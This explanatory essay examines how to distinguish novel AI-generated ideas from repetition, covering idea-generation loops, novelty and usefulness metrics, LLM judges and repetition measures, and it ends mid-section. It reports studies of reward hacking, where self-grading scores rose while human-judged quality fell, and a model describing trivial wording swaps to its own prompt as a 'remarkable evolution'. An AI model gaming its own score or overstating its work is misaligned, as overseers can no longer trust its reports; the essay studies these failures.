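# How to Tell Whether an AI's Ideas Are Original or Only Elaborate Repetition

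## What counts as a new idea and what counts as going in circles

Automated idea generation is the use of software to propose hypotheses, designs, methods or research questions. Most current systems use large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Many run in a loop in which one call to a model produces an idea, another call comments on it, and the result becomes material for the next round. The *generator* is the whole system, whether it consists of a single model or a long chain of calls. It has no natural stopping point, so a night's run may produce ten thousand paragraphs that all read like proposals. Some may be new, but others will reword ideas the loop produced an hour earlier. The owner, or the loop itself, needs a way to identify the ones worth keeping.

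### The daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern described a simple loop of this kind. Gwern observed that people keep stumbling on connections while their minds are idle, whereas a language model runs only when someone gives it a task. Gwern therefore proposed giving models an equivalent of idle time.

The program draws two pieces of text at random from a database and prompts a model to find a link between them that is not obvious, such as an analogy or a problem that two distant fields share. The model writes up its most interesting finding. In a second step, a model prompted to act as a critic rates the finding from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness, where a 10 for novelty means "paradigm-shifting", and adds a short justification. The program stores good findings in the database, so it can later draw them and pair them with other text.

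Gwern thinks combining items in pairs is probably enough, because a stored link between A and B can later be paired with C. A database of 1,000 items holds 499,500 pairs, and each new item adds at least 1,000 more, which may help explain why Gwern expects the process to be hard to exhaust. But the number of pairs doesn't measure the number of new ideas, and a worthless finding that the critic mistakenly accepts adds as many pairs as a good one.

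Nearly all the pairs produce nothing useful, but the owner pays for every one. Gwern guesses from the human case that daydreaming might multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20. In the same passage he also mentions two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, so the estimate is very loose. Spending this much is a bet that judging ideas is easier than producing them, just as most people can laugh at a pun they could never have come up with. Gwern worries that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial", since a long enough search will also find bad ideas that the critic mistakes for good ones.

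The essay starts from the premise that language models had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough, which is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes several other AI results from the six months before. The problem of sorting new ideas from repetition remains, however. The Riemann hypothesis had been a precise question since 1859, and a computer could check the answer. A loop that draws its own pairs of concepts also poses its own questions, and most of those have no such check.

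People who build loops to generate ideas with language models quickly find that the models tend to make vague links. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software developer Goedecke describes trying one with five 2025 models: o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Given fungal networks and touch screens, they might suggest touch screens that exploit the networked nature of fungi, with no workable account of what that would be. Results improved when Goedecke restricted the raw material to mechanisms and gave the loop one specific problem. It also had to be a problem Goedecke knew well, because in unfamiliar fields it was often impossible to tell a good idea from a bad one. The loop produced a few promising ideas. This is one developer's account, without counts, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *ReMIND* (2026), a more formal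 system in which a "dream" step makes unusual combinations and a "judge" step filters them, had a similar yield, with good ideas in only some of the runs.

### New to whom, and good for what

New combinations of ideas are easy to produce. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) revives a medieval device of three revolving disks. Its program takes elements from three lists, fits them into a template, and has a language model write a title and an abstract. Three lists of a hundred elements each would give a million raw ideas. The philosopher Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, had already granted that a computer "could merrily produce novel combinations till Kingdom come", but asked whether they would be of any interest. For Boden, a combination is worth keeping only if there is some intelligible link between its ideas.

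Psychologists' standard definition of creativity, named after a 2012 article by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, requires both originality and effectiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that many readers find the same idea in Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense". For an AI, originality becomes *novelty*, meaning how much of an idea's content is absent from a stated body of earlier work, and effectiveness becomes *usefulness*, meaning whether the idea leads to something that works, that is true or that people use.

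How the two should combine matters more than it may seem. If someone simply averages them, an idea with a novelty of 0.9 and no usefulness at all gets 0.45, a respectable mark for an aeroplane made of cinder blocks. That example comes from Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, who propose a weighted geometric mean instead:

C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1

Here U is usefulness and O is originality, both from 0 to 1, and the exponents set how much each counts. If either is zero, the whole score is zero, however high the other is. With equal weights, the cinder-block aeroplane scores 0, and an idea with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. In an extended version, Kim and Runco add a term for authentic intention, which they set to zero for anything a machine makes alone. Because that term depends on who or what made the idea, it cannot help anyone choose among ten thousand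 paragraphs from the same machine.

Some philosophers deny that an idea must be useful to be creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, who would call an elaborate torture device creative even though it fails at torture. They may be right about the word, but the owner of a loop still needs to know whether a thing works. The simplest way to avoid the dispute is to report novelty and usefulness as separate numbers before anyone combines them.

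Boden calls an idea psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Calculus would have been new to Newton even if Leibniz had got there first. When two people make the same discovery, we can often find out whether the second had read the first. A language model has been trained on a large share of everything in print, so its output alone does not show whether it rediscovered a familiar method or recalled it. It is also easy to call an idea new when it is only new to the reader. Goedecke's promising ideas were new in this sense, because Goedecke had not thought of them. Such ideas are worth having, but showing that an idea is new to the reader is a weaker finding than showing that it is new to the world.

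### Rumination and elaboration

Most research on going in circles is about unhappy people. The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema described depressive rumination as focusing "passively and repetitively" on one's symptoms of distress and the circumstances around them (quoted in Watkins, 2008, *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*). *Rethinking Rumination* (2008) reviews evidence that rumination deepens depression and impairs problem solving.

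Some kinds of rumination seem more harmful than others. *Rumination Reconsidered* (Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2003) took the usual 22-item questionnaire and removed 12 items that overlapped with symptoms of depression. The remaining items formed two groups of five whose answers rose and fell together. One group was *brooding*, with items such as thinking "Why can't I handle things better?", and the other was *reflection*, with items such as writing down one's thoughts and analysing them. The team interviewed 1,130 Californian adults twice over a year. Brooding at the first interview correlated at 0.37 with depression at the second, and reflection at 0.08. So reflection looks much less harmful than brooding, though these results don't show that it helps.

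Repetition is not a fault in itself. Watkins counts planning and rehearsal as repetitive thought, and in one account he reviews, the test is whether the repetition moves a person towards the goal that prompted it. The same applies to machines. A generator's *rumination* is returning to the same content without adding anything that someone could test or use. *Elaboration* is adding words, parts or detail to an idea, and it becomes rumination when the additions change nothing of substance. A generator that returns to an old idea with a way of testing it is not ruminating, however often it has returned to that idea before.

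The analogy with human rumination should go no further. Human rumination is a response to low mood, and psychologists measure it by asking people what they do when they feel sad. The evidence about a model's loop is its text, and its repetitions have more ordinary causes. When Goedecke repeatedly asked a model for a concrete fact, it kept returning the same small set of facts, which can be explained without reference to mood. One parallel is that Watkins lists abstract versus concrete thinking among the things that may separate harmful repetition from helpful repetition, and Goedecke's loop improved when it dealt with mechanisms. Not much can be concluded from this, because nothing in the psychology predicts what a different prompt will do.

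### One route planner, five outputs

An invented case makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. A delivery company has a program that assigns parcels to vans and puts each van's stops in order. It takes 40 minutes every morning. The company wants it faster and sets a loop to work on the problem. In an early round the loop proposed dividing the city into zones and planning each zone separately, and that idea is now in its database. The next night it returns five outputs, all with high marks from its own critic:

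1. Partition the delivery area into sectors and optimise the stops within each. This is the zone idea in other words.
2. Plan by zones, with a zone-health monitor, a coordination layer and an adaptive feedback module. None of the additions changes which routes the program examines.
3. Start with a separate trip for every customer, then merge trips in order of the distance each merger saves. The loop has not proposed this before, and it works, but operations researchers have had the method in print since the 1960s.
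4. Give every stop a musical key and prefer routes whose keys harmonise. Nobody has published this. The program runs exactly as slowly with it as without it.
5. Abandon a half-built route as soon as it fails a certain quick test, because no way of finishing such a route can beat the best one already in hand. Rules that prune a search in this manner are common, but no earlier work contains this particular test. Running time falls to 25 minutes and the routes are as good as before.

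Outputs 1 and 2 are rumination, and output 2 reaches it through elaboration. If one of output 2's modules had redrawn the zones when traffic changed, the company would have had something to try, and output 2 would not count as rumination. Output 4 is what Kant called original nonsense. Output 5 is the only one that is both new to the world and useful.

Output 3 has no value as a discovery, but if the company's engineers had never heard of the method, it might be the second most useful of the five. Whether to keep it depends on whether the company wants a faster planner or a patent. Each item comes with a comment only because the example is invented, and a real owner would see just five confident paragraphs.

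### Measuring likeness and judging merit

To catch output 1, a program has to recognise the same idea in different wordings. In mathematics, a program can do this exactly. Kim and Runco describe a scoring system for mathematical tasks that first rewrites each answer in a standard form, so that x + x and 2x become identical, and then looks for a match among earlier answers. Ideas in ordinary prose have no standard form, so programs usually compare *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, that represents a text's meaning. A neural network produces it after being trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. "Zones" and "sectors" should therefore have similar embeddings. Two proposals about delivery vans may also have similar embeddings even if only one of them works, because an embedding captures much of a text's topic but not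 whether its claims are true.

*Cosine distance* turns two embeddings into one number. For lists a and b it is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a as an arrow in space. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Take lists of only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the products sum to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 and the distance is 0.04: nearly the same meaning. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the products cancel and the distance is 1. A reworded idea almost never reaches exactly 0, which weakens the veto in Kim and Runco's formula. If someone used cosine distance as O, a copy at distance 0.04 with a usefulness of 0.9 would still score about 0.19.

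The *reference pool* is the collection of earlier texts or ideas against which novelty is measured, and a common novelty score is the distance to the nearest item in it. Output 3 looks new compared with the loop's own database but not compared with the operations research literature. In practice, Boden's two kinds of newness differ in which pool is used. Adding items to a pool can lower this kind of score but never raise it, so the score is an upper bound on what a more complete pool would give. Every pool is incomplete, since none includes, for example, a delivery firm's unpublished code.

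Distance does not measure merit, so many researchers also use an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or compares ideas, whether or not it wrote them. The judge can score one idea at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging), and enough pairwise choices yield a ranking. A ranking doesn't show whether any of the ideas is good, because one would still have come first if the loop had returned only outputs 1, 2 and 4. A pointwise score is meant to show how good an idea is on its own, but someone has to check whether a 7 means the same thing from one idea to the next.

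### Scores from inside the loop and from outside

An *internal score* is a rating that comes from the generator itself or from a critic inside its loop. Gwern's three marks out of ten are internal, even though a separate prompt produces them. An *external metric* is a measure that someone computes outside the generator and that the generator cannot set just by stating a value. The same language model can produce either, depending on whether its marks feed back into the loop as the loop's own rating or come from a check that the loop does not control.

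External metrics differ greatly in how much information they use from outside the generator's outputs. A repetition count uses almost none, since it compares the outputs with one another, though that is enough to expose output 1. Distance from a reference pool adds what other people have written. The change in an observer's expectations depends on what the observer already believes about the subject, and if the observer is another model, those beliefs also come mostly from text. An LLM judge draws on similar text and adds a preference about what makes an idea good, while a human expert can also remember things that looked good and failed. An experiment, a run of the code or a machine-checked proof gives a result that no one's opinion can change, such as the 25 minutes on the clock. Later use by researchers draws on the most outside information, because it combines many people's tests and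 choices over years, along with their fashions. Using more outside information does not make a metric more reliable for a given purpose. For example, timing would settle output 5 within a morning, while other firms might take years to adopt the rule or never hear of it.

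## Why a system's score of its own ideas is not enough

An internal score costs almost nothing and arrives in seconds, so loops like Gwern's rely on one. The critic in the invented route-planner example gave high marks even to the reworded zone idea, and there is a simple argument for expecting the same from real loops:

1. The critic shares the generator's knowledge and blind spots, because it is often the same model with a different prompt.
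2. The critic cannot take account of papers or facts that it lacks.
3. If the loop works to raise the score, the score rises whether or not the ideas improve.

All three steps are partly right. There are also tasks on which a model marks its own work quite well.

### Where self-critique works

The case for internal scores rests on Gwern's bet that judging is easier than producing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives clear examples. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can check a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. A proof may take a mathematician years to find, but the proof checker Lean can verify it in seconds. In both examples a procedure outside the model does the checking, so they support using an external checker more strongly than they support relying on the model's own opinion.

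*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's opinion of its own work could improve that work. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with no further training. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. These models are long out of date, but the differences between tasks are still instructive. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and coverage rose from 15% to 45% when the model had to work 20 to 30 given concepts into a sentence. On maths problems, the score only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good for 94% of the maths answers. The gains in maths were above 5% when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

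A likely explanation is that a missing word or a dull reply can be spotted by reading the text, while a slip in a calculation may stay hidden until someone redoes the calculation. Self-critique seems to work where the draft and the instructions contain everything needed to judge the result, and where the model can recognise a fault. This covers part of usefulness, since a critic can notice that a proposal has no mechanism, or that musical keys have nothing to do with how fast a program runs. It does not cover novelty, because the reference pool is not in the draft or the instructions.

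### Shared blind spots

A model that overlooks an error in its own draft may lack the knowledge to see it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Everything else stayed the same. The size of the blind spot is

B = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

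A blind spot of 0% means that a model corrects its own errors as often as it corrects errors from elsewhere, and 100% means that it never corrects its own. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average by 89.3%. Much of this failure is therefore not due to missing knowledge, and a critic that receives the idea in a fresh prompt, as Gwern's does, may avoid some of it.

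However, Tsui had planted those errors, and the measure counts only errors that a model can fix when someone else makes them. In a further test, Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and not corrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Shared blind spots would produce such low rates, but so would very hard questions.

Using a different model as the critic helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared which of 150 planted errors different reviewers found. The errors found by two sessions of one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37% to 46% for pairs of different models. This evidence is weak because Song could not verify some of the records. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer,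 share a base architecture, or are both more accurate. Models on a panel also make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that its ten LLM judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### What a second look adds

A critic that lacks a fact might still make up for it by thinking again. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured how much a second look adds. A model answers a question, then sees its answer and may revise it. The team repeats this ten times, and pₖ is the share of runs with the correct answer after pass k. The information gain of a revision, in bits, is

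ΔIₖ = log₂ pₖ − log₂ pₖ₋₁

If four runs in ten were right before the revision and eight in ten are right after it, the gain is 1 bit. If the number falls from eight to four, the gain is −1 bit. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is accuracy on another scale. The new scale lets them compare tasks with different scoring systems.

They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. On multiple-choice maths questions, the gain was about zero. When the models guessed a film review's star rating, revision increased the squared error of all five, by between 5% (Mistral Large) and 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Human annotators who followed the same procedure reduced their error by about 18%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points on the maths questions. The one exception, which the paper's text overlooks, was a test of reasoning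 about time, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly higher (by 1.8 points) when it revised its answer than when it answered afresh.

Perhaps one revision is too few. The team therefore ran up to five passes on the maths questions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in three ways:

- In self-revision, the model revised its own latest answer.
- In self-ensemble revision, it first saw independent answers that it had given to the same question.
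- In cross-model revision, it first saw the other model's answer.

Any gain came almost entirely from the first revision, and later revisions added about zero. Seeing another model's answer helped only when that model was the stronger of the two, and only once.

Tao and colleagues conclude that without outside information, revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer. This seems too strong as a general law, because a model may need a second attempt to multiply two large numbers even though the question alone determines the product. The experiment shows that these models gained little when asked to look again. Part of the harm came from the prompt, which told the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, since a neutral prompt reduced the damage to the film ratings. None of the tasks involved generating ideas.

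For novelty, though, the strong claim is close to true. However long a model thinks, it can't work out that the trip-merging method in output 3 is old if it has no record of that method. A little outside information can help a lot. When the team told GPT-4o only whether its answer was right, its accuracy rose to 86.5%, compared with 79.1% when it revised its answers without help.

### A novelty threshold that almost everything passed

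The obvious remedy is to let the critic search the literature. In *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, Choi and Song (2026) built a system that does this and used it on 30 machine learning research problems. GPT-5 received summaries of existing methods and combined the methods into a new one. The critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then searched the academic database Semantic Scholar up to ten times and rated the new method's novelty from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 4, GPT-5 received the critic's reasons and the earlier work the critic had found, then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The critic's rating is an internal score because it determines whether GPT-5 tries again, but this critic was better equipped than most.

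The loop rarely had to repeat. When the summaries were chosen from other fields to suit the problem, 28 of the 30 methods passed at the first attempt, and 26 did when the summaries were drawn at random. More than 24 of the 30 ratings in each group were exactly 4. Choi and Song blame the evaluation, and they are probably right. A method could earn a 4 by combining known mechanisms in a way that the critic's search had not found, and new combinations are easy to produce, as the Llull machine shows. The owner can't use a threshold that nearly every idea passes to decide which ideas to keep.

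The few methods that failed the first time did very well on the second attempt. Both methods in the first group received a 5, and the four in the second group averaged 4.75. The critic's comments may have improved the methods, or GPT-5 may only have addressed the complaints in a way that raised the critic's scores. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell. In one case that Choi and Song examine closely, the search also missed an active line of related work, so the method's 4 meant only that it was new compared with what the search had found.

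### When the loop works to raise the score

To find out whether a rising score means rising quality, someone has to measure quality separately. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 edited each essay and another copy graded it and suggested changes. Three human annotators graded each version by the same criteria, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

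GPT-3.5's grades climbed well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. When it saw a single essay without the conversation that had produced it, its grades stayed close to the humans', so it was not simply a generous grader. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the editor and the grader saw different amounts of the conversation history. GPT-4's grades were still too high, but by the end the human grades were rising as well.

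The rubric had four parts, and GPT-3.5 and the humans agreed strongly on only one, grammar and punctuation. On the other three, including the development and uniqueness of the ideas, the human grades levelled off or fell. This is discouraging for a loop that generates ideas, because the grader was unreliable at judging them. But the evidence comes from essays and old models.

The effect is starker when the score changes the model itself. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths problems by rewarding each answer that matched the most common of the model's own answers. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The reason is visible in an idealised version of a single training step:

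p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the most common answer, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its previous state. If e^(1/β) is 2, an answer with a probability of 60% rises to 75% and then to about 86%. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is correct, so training helps where the model's first preference was right and does harm where it was wrong. Careful tuning only delayed the decline, but the researchers avoided it by using very small training sets.

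Filtering ideas doesn't change the model's weights, but picking the highest-scoring of ten thousand paragraphs can still favor ones that the score overrates. This is why Gwern worried about long searches.

### Six models rewriting their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied a loop in which a model revised its own system prompt with no outside score. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, and each run started with an empty one. In every round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new version, tried it out in test conversations it had designed and wrote an evaluation. It then either committed the draft as the next version or ended the run by declaring convergence, meaning it judged that no further change would help.

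Stroganov ran six models under three instructions. In one, the model had no set goal; in another, it had to make itself happier; and in the third, it had to produce a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. Each combination had three runs, for a total of 54, and most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared convergence in every run, often within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to round 101 to see whether it would stop by itself, and it did not.

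The long GPT-4o run is a clear case of rumination. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, while about 30% of its distinct words typically changed in each round. Between versions 49 and 50, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded", "Adaptive" became "Dynamic" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". The eight sections stayed the same, but GPT-4o described the change in its note as a "remarkable evolution".

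According to Stroganov, each version registered as new because its wording had changed. GPT-4o detected that the text was different but didn't check whether the difference had any effect. In 531 test conversations under the instruction to improve, it never put the same question to an old and a new version in the same round. Grok-4 made the opposite mistake of adding tiny details to an almost fixed text. It once added "health literacy" to a list and described the change in its note as "a genuine step forward".

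To find out whether the committed changes made any difference, Stroganov ran a blind audit of the runs that aimed at improvement. For each change in a sample, the audit used a question from the model's own tests and generated one new answer under the old prompt and one under the new. A judge chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, then chose again with the order swapped. If the two choices disagreed, the answers counted as indistinguishable. The audit made 76 comparisons across five models. Gemini-3 Pro is missing because its base model was no longer available.

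| Model | Runs converged (of 9) | Drafts rejected | New version better | Old version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each audited model acted as its own judge, using the old prompt, and a second judge with no prompt gave similar results. So the audit shows whether a model can tell its versions apart, not whether one is better. GPT-4o's result is also ambiguous. Its choice changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, which would happen if the answers were equally good, but also if GPT-4o had a strong bias toward one position. GPT-5.1's result is more informative because it had committed the changes itself, yet when judging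 blind it preferred the old version more than twice as often as the new one.

The audit can't establish that the Claude models have good judgement, although the table shows that they rejected most of their drafts and then stopped. Most of their wins came from the first commit, where the alternative was no prompt at all. Only six comparisons tested their later changes, and these split two, two and two. A model that stops after one or two rounds leaves almost nothing to audit, and a program that always stopped after the first round would also converge in 100% of runs. Stroganov also found that none of the 631 notes and declarations, from the Claude models or any other, considered whether a difference between two versions might be noise.

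The percentages are imprecise because the study ran each combination only three times. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how models from late 2026 would behave.

### Confidence and perplexity

Some methods skip the written verdict and read a number directly from the model. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

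PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came t-th. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of one fiftieth, it is 50. Confidence scores are close relatives. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), the common ones measure how far the model's probability is concentrated on a few continuations.

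Perplexity depends on wording as much as on content, so high perplexity is not a reliable sign of novelty. Calling the loop's delivery zones "cantons" raises the perplexity without changing the idea. Spelling mistakes also raise it. But the new pruning rule in output 5 might have a low perplexity if the model had just written a page of reasoning that led up to it, because each word would then be easy to predict.

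Treating a model's confidence as a sign of quality is no safer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that confidence scores are calculated without a reference answer. The calculation doesn't compare the idea with a reference pool of earlier work either, so the score can't show whether someone published the idea decades ago. A model may well be most confident about methods that appeared many times in its training data.

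He and colleagues also studied training that rewards confidence directly. Two of their rewards averaged the model's certainty over all the tokens in an answer. The Qwen model learned to pad its answers with repeated text, because repeating a likely phrase raises that average. A loop that used such a score to pick its best ideas could end up selecting repetitive ones.

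## Measuring repetition across rounds and across a set of ideas

A program that counts repeated phrases would have detected the padding that raised the Qwen model's confidence. Such a count takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, which makes it a natural first external metric to try. It can be used on a single line of thought that keeps repeating itself, as GPT-4o's did for 101 rounds, or on a large set of separate outputs that contains far fewer ideas than paragraphs.

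### Repeated phrases and varied words

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, measured repetition in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains, the long working-out the model writes before it answers. Their 5-gram repetition rate is the share of five-word sequences in a text that are repeats. A text of N words has N − 4 such sequences. Suppose a loop writes the zone idea from the route-planner example, "Divide the city into zones and plan each zone separately", twice in a row. The text has 20 words, and therefore 16 five-word sequences. Six of them have occurred before, so the rate is 37.5%.

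They also measured how varied the words are, using lexical entropy adjusted for length:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here p(w) is the number of times the word w occurs, divided by N, and the sum runs over all the different words. H is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the text repeats a single word. The zone sentence scores 1, and two copies of it score 0.77.

Harder maths problems were associated with more verbatim repetition and less varied wording. One problem was how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. DeepSeek-R1 soon reached the correct answer, 720. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, returned to 240 in the 13th cycle of reconsideration, and had reached 480 by the 20th.

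The trend with difficulty may be partly due to text length. Words such as "the" recur in any long text, while log₂ N keeps growing, so H tends to fall as a text gets longer even if its content never repeats. A fair comparison needs texts of similar length, or fixed-size windows cut from longer ones.

### New phrases, growth and drift

A loop often repeats itself from one round to the next without repeating anything within a round. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used four measures to follow a text through successive turns. If V(t) is the embedding of the text at turn t, they are:

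- Lexical novelty = (two- and three-word phrases at turn t that occurred at no earlier turn) / (all such phrases at turn t)
- Growth factor = (words at turn t) / (words at turn 1), with lines in place of words for code
- Drift from origin = cosine distance between V(1) and V(t)
- Turn-to-turn volatility = cosine distance between V(t − 1) and V(t)

Drift and volatility are more informative together. A loop that alternates between two ideas has high volatility at every turn, but its drift returns to zero every second turn.

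Outputs 1 and 2 of the route-planner example show how these measures can mislead. Suppose the zone sentence is turn 1 and the two outputs follow it. For comparison, suppose the loop also produces "Divide the city into zones and plan each zone separately, redrawing them when traffic changes", which would give the company something to try. An invented three-entry embedding gives (3, 4, 0) for the zone sentence, (4, 3, 0) for output 1, (2, 2, 1) for output 2 and (3, 4, 1) for the traffic version.

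| Text | Lexical novelty | Growth factor | Drift from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (sectors for zones) | 100% | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Output 2 (zones plus modules) | 100% | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Zones that follow the traffic | 37% | 1.5 | 0.02 |

Outputs 1 and 2, the useless ones, get the maximum score for lexical novelty because they share no two-word phrase with the zone sentence or with each other. The traffic version repeats the whole sentence and adds five words, so only 10 of its 27 phrases are new. By embedding distance, outputs 1 and 2 are close to the original, but the traffic version is even closer. Output 2 and the traffic version have the same growth factor. An owner who kept the text with the most new phrases or the most drift would discard the traffic version, which is the only one worth testing.

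### Twelve rounds of improvement

Javaji and colleagues ran four models through twelve turns: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the part about ideas, they used 50 tasks. A model received a keyword and wrote a scientific idea of 100 to 200 words. At each later turn it saw only its latest version and an instruction. Three instructions were vague, such as "improve it". Another asked for a more novel and surprising idea, and another for a more practical one. These are the averages at turn 12 under the instruction to be more novel:

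| Model | Lexical novelty | Drift from origin | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.734 | 0.207 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.812 | 0.657 | 0.147 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.618 | 0.702 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.384 | 0.028 |

By the last turn, Llama's text had grown to more than 16 times its original length, and Claude's to 4.21 times. Llama's lexical novelty was 0.084, compared with 0.843 for Claude. Under the other four instructions, Llama's was lower still, between 0.040 and 0.055. Llama seems to have copied most of its previous version each time and added a little. But a small percentage of a very long text can still be a fair amount of text. Multiplying the averages suggests that Llama's last turn contained new phrases equal to about 1.3 times the length of its first idea, compared with about 3.5 times for Claude, which is a much smaller gap than the one between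 their novelty scores.

The high scores don't prove that the ideas got better either. For the keyword "ocean currents", Claude began with swarms of small sensors that follow currents and map them. By turn 3 it had reached quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-sized mind. The ocean then became liquefied nostalgia, later a deleted browser history, and finally the universe's unfinished autobiography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, gave every version from turn 3 onwards 9 out of 10 for originality and 1 out of 10 for feasibility. For most of the run, Claude kept swapping one metaphor for another, and none of the later versions offered anything to test. A phrase count would completely miss this rumination because the vocabulary was new at every turn.

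This is a single conversation, and perhaps an extreme one. The averages for the instruction to be more practical are better evidence. Under that instruction, Claude's lexical novelty was 0.827 at turn 12, almost the same as under the novelty instruction, yet its ideas had reached near-perfect feasibility scores by turn 8. So a practical proposal and a surreal one can both have a lexical novelty above 0.8.

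Growth in program length is a useful warning sign. Claude's programs grew more than 40-fold under vague instructions, and Javaji and colleagues report that correctness typically peaked in the first turns and then collapsed. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with a bonus for longer reasoning. The reasoning got longer, but the growth late in training tended to come with more cyclic repetition.

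### How fast revisions settle

Some loops come to rest. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. The instruction was to improve the writing while preserving every claim, method and number. They measured each change by edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. The average change Δ after t revisions closely followed a curve:

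Δₜ ≈ A·e^(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070

According to the curve, the first revision changes about 6.5% of the text. The part of the change above c then shrinks by about 60% with each revision, until only edits of about 0.7% remain. Wu and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping once two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and change its word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met the rule, on average after two or three revisions.

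Here the text settled because the job was nearly done. In a sample of ten abstracts, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the last version every time. The rule suits copy-editing, where the content is fixed from the start, but it would be a poor guide for a loop that generates ideas. A loop that keeps substituting new synonyms, as GPT-4o's did, could run forever under it.

### Loops in wording and loops in meaning

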